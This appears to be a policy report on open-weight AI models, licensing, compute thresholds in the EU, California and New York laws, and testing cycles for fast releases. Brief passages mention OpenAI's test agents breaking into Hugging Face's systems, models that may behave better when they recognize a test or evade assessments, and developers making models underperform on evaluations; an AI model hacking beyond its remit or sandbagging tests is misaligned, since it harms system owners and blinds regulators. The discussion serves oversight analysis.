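| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | own; very large hosting companies need a security review |
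| MiniMax (China) | M3 | by September 2026 | own; agreement needed above a revenue limit, some uses banned |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | spring 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | Nvidia's own; commercial use allowed |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | own; sellers of access with over $20 million in revenue need an agreement |
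| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | own; limits resale by companies with over $20 million in revenue |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | modified MIT; companies that sell access need an agreement |

Smaller developers in several other countries release open-weight models. In South Korea, Motif released Motif-3 under an MIT licence, and Upstage released Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model described in Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026). Sarvam in India, Cohere in Canada and LLM360, a project of the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, also publish weights. LLM360's K2-V2 appears in Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#17)* (2026).

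*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews the ten main open-weight releases from 27 January to 17 February 2026. Eight came from seven Chinese developers, one from the American company Arcee AI and one from the Canadian company Cohere.

### Few developers train their own models

Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, hosted 1.88 million models in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of them had fewer than 200 downloads. Many models on the site are compressed copies or adaptations of someone else's model. Cisco, for example, made Antares 1B by retraining IBM's small Granite model for security work.

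The number of original language models is far smaller. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track every prominent open language model since ChatGPT, and their list has about 1,500 entries. Even that is generous, because it counts versions separately and Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 66. When they sort the developers by region, they name 13 in China, 9 in the United States and 2 in Europe. (One of the nine, AI21 Labs, has its headquarters in Israel.)

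At least eight developers have released open models with more than 650 billion parameters. Five are Chinese (Alibaba, Ant Group, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai), two are American (Meta and Amazon) and one is French (Mistral).

In August 2026, Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#23)* noted that more companies were training strong models, although many observers had expected rising training costs to shrink this group. The total effort easily costs each company hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

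### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

The easiest way to see which open models lead is to look at which ones other developers adapt. In December 2023, 57% of new adaptations on Hugging Face started from a Mistral model, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta then released Llama 3 in a range of useful sizes, and Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. By February 2026 it had fallen to 11%, and Qwen's share was 69%.

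Alibaba's rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. That December DeepSeek released V3, which put the best Chinese open model ahead of the best American one in LMArena's votes. Llama had a large head start in total downloads, so Chinese models didn't pass American ones on that measure until late July 2025, and Qwen didn't pass Llama until September.

Meta sped up the change by releasing a weak model. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and its two versions scored only 18 and 13 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Critics also alleged that benchmark answers were in its training data, according to *Life After Llama*. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work.

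The first result was Muse Spark, which was released in April 2026 and scored 52 on the index. It was the first Meta model that outsiders could not download. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and a few selected customers could use it through an API. The Decoder attributed the change to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending on data centers and staff. Wang said at the time that Meta planned to open later versions.

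Meta did so within six months. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). On 15 October Meta released the weights of a full-sized Muse Spark, which has 816 billion parameters according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

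### Downloads, adaptations and paid use

The Chinese share of open-model use ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on what researchers count:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | downloads of all kinds of AI model | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Lambert and Brand | downloads of language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | open models in research papers that use one model family | 2026 | 60.5% |
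| Lambert and Brand | new adaptations of language models | February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand, with OpenRouter's data | tokens from the ten most used open models | January 2026 | 73% |

The 17% was slightly more than the American share in the same year (15.8%). It looks out of place partly because Longpre and colleagues include models for images, speech and video, and credit each download to whoever uploaded the copy. The largest single uploader that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Downloads of its copies of Qwen models counted towards the community's share and not Alibaba's.

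Lambert and Brand leave out such copies and count only downloads of the original developers' releases. Their totals through March 2026 are 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. Qwen alone had 942 million, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. A company can download Kimi K3 once and serve a million customers from that copy. An automated software test that fetches a tiny model every hour adds 720 downloads a month without anyone using the model. Longpre and colleagues reduce the overcounting by counting one download per user per day, which would cut the test's monthly total to 30. They also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching them.

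About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the counts mostly describe small models. In February 2026 six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, six times as many as the next model in its size class. Downloads of large models, where Alibaba does not lead, are a better guide to how widely dangerous capabilities have spread.

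The marketplace OpenRouter comes closer to measuring paid use. Its data show Meta's share of open-model tokens falling from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, but they cover only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Llama model made the list. The shares also change fast, so these figures may already be badly out of date. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27% of the tokens. Longpre and colleagues decided not to rely on OpenRouter because it has a limited set of users and attracts those looking for models they can't easily buy elsewhere.

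Research papers offer a check that doesn't depend on either website. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the single-family papers and gpt-oss in 0.7%, so gpt-oss-120b is not popular with researchers despite its many downloads. Scientists have reasons most customers don't to prefer open models, such as being able to look inside them and repeat an experiment later.

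All five measures compare open models with one another. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue.

### Licences in practice

In September 2026 Brand and Lambert saw Western companies loosening their licences and Chinese companies tightening theirs. Google and Meta had switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had added conditions. The pattern lasted about a month, until Mistral and Meta put limits on hosting companies in October. Amazon did the same in December.

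A cloud company with $50 million in yearly revenue can sell access to gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 without asking for permission. It needs an agreement with the developer to sell access to Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 or Muse Spark Open, and it is over Amazon's limit for Ergo. A company of the same size that only runs these models for its own staff can use nearly all of them freely.

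Under Z.ai's condition, a company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. Amazon's revenue exceeds that in a week, so it would need Z.ai's approval to offer the model on its cloud service. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which leaves some companies unsure whether the condition applies to them.

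### Why companies give models away

A company can profit from giving away a model if it sells something people need to run it. Nvidia sells chips, and popular open models give people a reason to buy them. Amazon sells computing, and it launched Ergo together with a new chip built to run the model faster. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written to use Ergo on its servers, which many customers will find easier than running a model with 1.1 trillion parameters themselves.

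Amazon also saw an opening for an American model. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chips division, said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). That claim is doubtful, since Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta have also released open-weight models. His colleague Peter DeSantis said, more convincingly, that customers worry that new American rules could ban Chinese models or make companies disclose that they use them.

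Chinese startups release open weights mainly to get noticed and then sell subscriptions and API access. Z.ai's yearly revenue from such sales, projected from the latest month, reached $1 billion in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. To create curiosity, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter for free under the name "Ox Alpha", let users guess for days who had made it, and then published the weights under an MIT licence.

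### What could stop the releases

Lack of revenue is the most obvious threat to open-weight developers. Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* argues that closed developers can put their revenue into the next model, while open developers can't do the same because others can sell their models. The new licence conditions look like an attempt to fix this, since they stop rival hosts from selling a model without paying its developer. DeepSeek also raised the prices of its V4 models by up to fourfold in August 2026, though the top version still cost less than GLM-5.2.

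Investors have so far kept funding companies that release open-weight models. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and Z.ai was worth about $80 billion in August, ten times its value when it listed in January. If share prices fell, some of these companies might no longer be able to afford to give away their best models.

A shortage of chips could either hinder or encourage open-weight releases. In July, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished a data center with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips. Even if each chip matched an Nvidia H100, 10,000 of them would have less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A company with so few chips will struggle to train ever larger models, but it also can't serve many customers itself, so it loses less by letting others run its models.

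American restrictions on Chinese models would probably reduce their use in the United States but not stop their release. Chinese developers would still have customers in China and other countries, and American companies such as Amazon would have another reason to release their own open-weight models.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Safety worries have delayed at least one major release, that of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. Z.ai wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company did more training on GLM-5.2's unchanged base model.

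Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported, so the model card is only partly right to call its cybersecurity ability "emergent". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better the model also became at turning flaws into working attacks. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54%, compared with 78% for Fable 5. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 similar tasks, the number it solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105, compared with 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran most of these tests itself.

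During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the model. Customers could already use it through Z.ai's own service, so the delay applied only to the weights. Z.ai can refuse requests or close accounts on its service, but it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after it published the weights.

Two weeks is enough time to fix particular flaws and train the model to refuse more requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The security review in the new licence doesn't help much either, because it applies only to very large companies and an attacker would ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and made organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would make attacks much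 worse, though he also had a commercial reason to say so.

Releasing such models can also help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered free scans to open-source maintainers. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because safeguards made American frontier models refuse to help.

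Similarly, Mistral offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later, after acknowledging that the model could make real attacks easier. It gave a specialized security version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense.

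## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Many of the strongest open-weight models are probably exempt from the main laws on frontier AI, because these laws place duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Critics argue that as costs fall, any fixed threshold will soon cover ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. Both problems are real, but missing capable models is harder to fix.

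### The laws and their status

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not. The duties in the table come from Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 Key Definitions*, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

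| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Status in December 2026 | duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | starts January 2027 |
| Duties above the threshold | adversarial testing, cybersecurity, incident reports, cooperation with the EU's AI Office | transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | disclosures, risk documents and incident reports |
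| Role of revenue | none | above $500 million a year, also a published safety framework and risk summaries every three months | heaviest duties only above $500 million a year |

Amendments to the EU's AI Act in July 2026 postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI but left everything already in force unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. In March 2026, lawmakers removed a rule covering distilled models and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

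### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but gets benchmark scores only after training. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in a month. SB 53 therefore treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a run that will pass its threshold, and the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold.

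Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold excludes small developers without any further test. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run at about $155 million in 2024, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026).

Regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own count of training compute, though. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state a second source by also placing duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and RAISE cover only model developers.

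### The argument against a fixed number

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including many that are far behind the frontier.
2. Training methods improve, so developers can reach a given capability with less and less compute.
3. A fixed threshold will therefore burden developers of ordinary models while missing some of the capable ones.

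This is a reason to abandon compute thresholds only if models behind the frontier need no regulation and governments are unable or unwilling to change the threshold or add another test.

### How many models pass the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with all the compute in use for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the year's largest.

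They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets. The last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
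| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The early counts fit the forecast. Four models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Epoch AI counted 24 a year later and 30 by mid-April 2025. Six new models in three and a half months is about 21 a year. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, matching the median forecast. Two models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025, and in October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number at "only a few", so the forecast of seven by the end of that year may have been slightly high.

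There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for many of the newest models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. That is compatible with the forecast but doesn't test it closely.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside their 90% range. This check provides only limited support, because they had used the same years to set up the model. Growth of 4.1-fold a year may also be too fast, since the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. However, their data leave out less prominent models, which makes the forecast too low. Some of the models would not fall under the laws, such as those available only in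 China, and the EU's Act may not cover image and video generators.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Regulators' workload grows more slowly than the cumulative totals, which include models from earlier years, suggest. The median forecast is that 32 new models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast is 17 in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

#### A threshold that moves with the largest run

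Kumar and Manning project that a law covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would apply to about 15 new models a year (last column). The number would stay steady, so a regulator could plan for it.

But their assumptions more or less guarantee this result. If the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it together take 90% and average 39% of its size, there are about 14 such models (0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39)), however large the total is. In the real data the number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, so it neither stayed constant nor grew steadily.

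A legal threshold should move with the frontier if the law is meant to guard against the risk that the newest models may do something nobody has seen before. A moving threshold is less suited to a law aimed at a specific dangerous ability, because it could exempt a model that is no safer than before.

#### The burden on small developers

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

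The price of computing gives him some support. If a 10²⁶ run cost $155 million in 2024, a 10²⁵ run cost about $15 million. Chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the smaller run would cost about $7 million in 2026. Many startups can pay that, although the experiments before the final run cost more. The 10²⁶ threshold will have the same problem later. The think tank's analysts projected that a run of that size would cost $31 million in 2029, and at the 49% rate it would cost $21 million.

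Most of this objection doesn't apply to laws with revenue tests. Under SB 53, a startup that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but most of the law's requirements apply only if it also earns more than $500 million a year. Sacks's objection is stronger against a law with a low threshold and no revenue test, such as the EU's.

### Capable models below the threshold

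By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are all below even the EU's threshold, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above it. GPT-5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 is not a frontier model under California's definition, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish the state's transparency report for it. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

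These gaps will widen. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 will take less than 10²⁵ by the end of 2027. At the 16-fold rate estimated for catch-up, that tenfold drop would take ten months. A legislature that revises its definitions every few years can't keep up with even the slower rate.

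Leading companies are less likely to fall below a fixed compute threshold, because frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year and a company that follows the trend moves further above the threshold each year. GPT-5 shows that a leader can sometimes do without a record-sized run, but the models that a threshold misses will mostly come from companies that are catching up. These gaps are tolerable for a while if a law is meant to reveal new dangers when they first appear, but not if it is meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading.

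*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Capability that the count leaves out

Training compute used to be a fair guide to capability because developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that companies are turning to other methods, especially longer reasoning, and that this undermines laws based on the size of pretraining.

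**Reasoning training.** SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. But even an accurate total can be a poor guide to a model's ability. In Ord's illustration, o3's extra reinforcement learning added only about 9% to training compute. An increase of that size would take a model from 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 6.5 × 10²⁵, still well below California's threshold, with a large gain in ability. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability also came from further training on an unchanged base model.

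A distilled model's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. To address this, New York's original rule covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Regulators would have had to prove that one model learned from another, which is difficult when the developer keeps its training data secret.

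**Heavy use at inference.** Developers and customers can also get more from a finished model by having it reason for longer or try many times, as OpenAI did with its o3 preview. Counts of training compute leave out this extra compute, and a regulator can't predict it because it depends on how much each user is willing to pay. A model that is harmless when a user spends 10 cents per task may not be harmless at $1,000, though extra spending doesn't let an old model do everything a newer one can.

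Because of these gaps, a model's compute count is closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what went into it. A high count is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a low count may still be capable.

### Changing the number

The simplest reply to the critics is that governments can update the threshold. The EU can raise or lower its own without passing a new law. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

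California made the definition harder to update. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust it, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York has given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

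The Institute for Law & AI argues that any numerical threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should design definitions that can be updated quickly and regularly. But frequent updates make it harder for a company planning next year's training run to know which rules will apply to it. Some people also distrust whoever would have the power to make the updates. After two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers federally, one early critic accepted that it wouldn't stop open-weight releases but still opposed it because the regulator could change the thresholds, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

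Updating the threshold also can't solve both problems at once, because raising it exempts more capable, efficient models along with more ordinary ones. To include DeepSeek-R1, the EU would have to lower its threshold to below 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would bring in many more models. At the end of 2023, 19 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP and only 4 were above 10²⁵.

### Adding other tests

Kumar and Manning cite a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The case for a filter is strong when models come out this fast. Tunguz counted about 20 releases a month from major companies, so a regulator who tested every one would test about 240 a year. By comparison, the median forecast for 2026 is 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

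Some laws add a second test to the compute threshold. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that pass both the compute threshold and a revenue test, so fewer developers face them. The EU's second test brings in more models, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Only the EU's approach can cover capable models that used little compute. Z.ai's sales were running at $1 billion a year in July 2026, but if its models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 places no duties on it.

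Each test requires different work from regulators:

| Test | What regulators need | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | the developer's count | regular updates, and some way to check the count |
| Compute relative to the largest run | a current figure for the largest run anywhere | one company's wrong or secret figure moves the threshold for all |
| Capability | access to the model, expert staff and new tests every few years | results only after training |
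| Revenue | company accounts | misses companies that build strong models before they earn much |
| Spending | detailed accounts of research and computing | disputes about which costs count |
| Number of users | usage figures from each service | nobody can count the users of a downloaded model |

A moving compute threshold would be hard to apply with today's information. Grok 4 has the largest training run in Epoch AI's list, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that estimate is speculative. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5 would be just above it. If Grok 4 had actually used 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 7 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 would be just below it. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by setting the threshold every three months, as Kumar and Manning suggest, but they would still need to know how much compute xAI used to train Grok 4.

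#### Testing capability directly

Lawmakers care about capability, so testing it directly would avoid most of the problems with compute thresholds. Running the tests is fairly cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so ten attempts cost $850. The experts who build the tests cost much more, and they have to keep replacing tests that stop being useful.

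Developers that want to avoid the duties would also have a reason to make their models score badly, and could do so by handing them over with a poor setup. Even an honest evaluator can understate a model's ability by using the wrong prompt. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for a month is harder to hide than a model's ability.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposal to create a state commission. The commission would regulate companies that pass a size test, based on factors such as valuation or spending, and whose systems exceed a capability threshold that the commission sets. The size test would limit how many companies the commission had to examine, but the commission would still need enough technical staff to define and defend the capability threshold.

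#### Regulating companies instead of models

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop frontier models instead of the individual models. Governments already do this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A threshold based on yearly research spending would count the experiments that a finished model's FLOP count leaves out, and a company couldn't avoid regulation by training an efficient model. The Institute for Law & AI instead prefers compute thresholds combined with other measures, at least for now.

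Spending is also hard to define. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. The $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on V3's final training run would just pass the $5 million test, but the $294,000 it spent turning V3 into R1 would not, unless R1's cost includes V3's. Whether DeepSeek passed $100 million for the year would depend on how the state counted chips the company already owned.

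A dollar threshold also corresponds to more compute as prices fall. SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. At the projected price for 2029, $100 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cost test would have exempted models trained with between 10²⁶ and about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This protects small developers, but it also exempts models that reproduce an earlier capability for less than $100 million.

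Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how the law defines one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, California officials said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines incidents largely by harm, such as death or injury, so a different FLOP threshold probably wouldn't have made the breach reportable.

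In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing during training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom asked lawmakers to pass the bill within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Standards for every company would make the compute threshold less important, but the state would have to check far more companies.

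## Testing and approval rules when models change every few weeks

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the law must also set when their models are tested, usually shortly before release. Critics say this can't work at the current pace because a careful test takes weeks and new versions arrive every few weeks, so either testers must rush or developers must delay releases.

People who want AI rules also worry that the rules will fall behind. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers of AI, said of perfect rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work".

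### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5.

Developers can take longer to test a model when they are worried about it. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Z.ai's security partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3, and CAISI, the US government's evaluator, published an assessment 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Four weeks is therefore a reasonable length for a serious test.

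A company that tests only its own models usually has time for a four-week test between releases. Such a test would have fitted into eight of the nine gaps between OpenAI's numbered releases since GPT-5, though only just in two of them. If OpenAI tested each model while it trained the next, every model would come out four weeks later, but releases would be just as frequent.

A regulator has to keep up with every company at once. With a new flagship every 8 days and four weeks per test, it would have three or four tests running at any time (28 ÷ 8 = 3.5). If tests took eight weeks, it would have seven. Testing every model from the major companies, about 20 a month, would mean running about 19 four-week tests at once. Faster releases therefore require more staff to run more tests at the same time.

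Staffing limits what a testing requirement can achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

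It is harder to say what testers can learn in four weeks. Computers can run a set of hacking tasks quickly, but experts need time to design new tests and look for unexpected weaknesses. Amodei has also warned that powerful models may evade assessments, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, running the same test for longer won't help much.

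### When an update counts as a new model

Most releases are small updates, so a regulator could save a lot of work by testing only the large releases. But it would then need a rule for telling the two apart, and companies would have a reason to call every release a small update.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anything a developer does to its model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are one model, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model. The developer therefore doesn't have to start over with each version, though the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to keep assessing them after release.

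The guidelines are more lenient towards an outside company that modifies someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An outsider could make an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, which added about 9% to training compute in Ord's illustration, and stay far below that threshold.

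The code of practice bases testing requirements on risk instead. A developer can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already fully assessed. For the risk in question, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and open no new route to harm, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A small, cheap version of a flagship could often qualify. A new flagship that is better at hacking couldn't qualify for less testing on hacking risk, even if its version number suggests a minor update.

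AI companies set their own triggers for retesting models before these rules existed. Early versions of their safety policies, from 2023 and 2024, called for a new assessment after effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a fourfold increase takes about six months. A company releasing a model every 52 days would ship three or four versions in that time. Anthropic therefore added a second trigger, six months of accumulated improvement from further training. The companies have since rewritten these policies.

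A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a report for every new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The July text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The wording is close to that of OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework. The definition is somewhat circular, because a developer may not know whether a change requires an assessment until it has done one. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write detailed criteria.

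Which earlier model a new release is compared with matters more than the exact size of the gain that triggers a test. Suppose a law required a full test whenever a model scored 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each model were compared with the release just before it, none of OpenAI's five releases after GPT-5 would need a test, because the largest single gain was 4 points, even though the gains totaled 8. If each were compared with the last fully tested model, starting with GPT-5, only GPT-5.3 Codex would need one, because it scored 5.9 points above GPT-5. The index is too noisy to serve as a legal trigger, but developers could avoid any rule that compares each version only with its predecessor by splitting a large gain across several small releases.

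An update that is small overall can also include a large change in one skill, as GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability showed. A regulator that sorts updates by general ability would still need to check each one for dangerous skills, at least quickly.

### The proposals of December 2026

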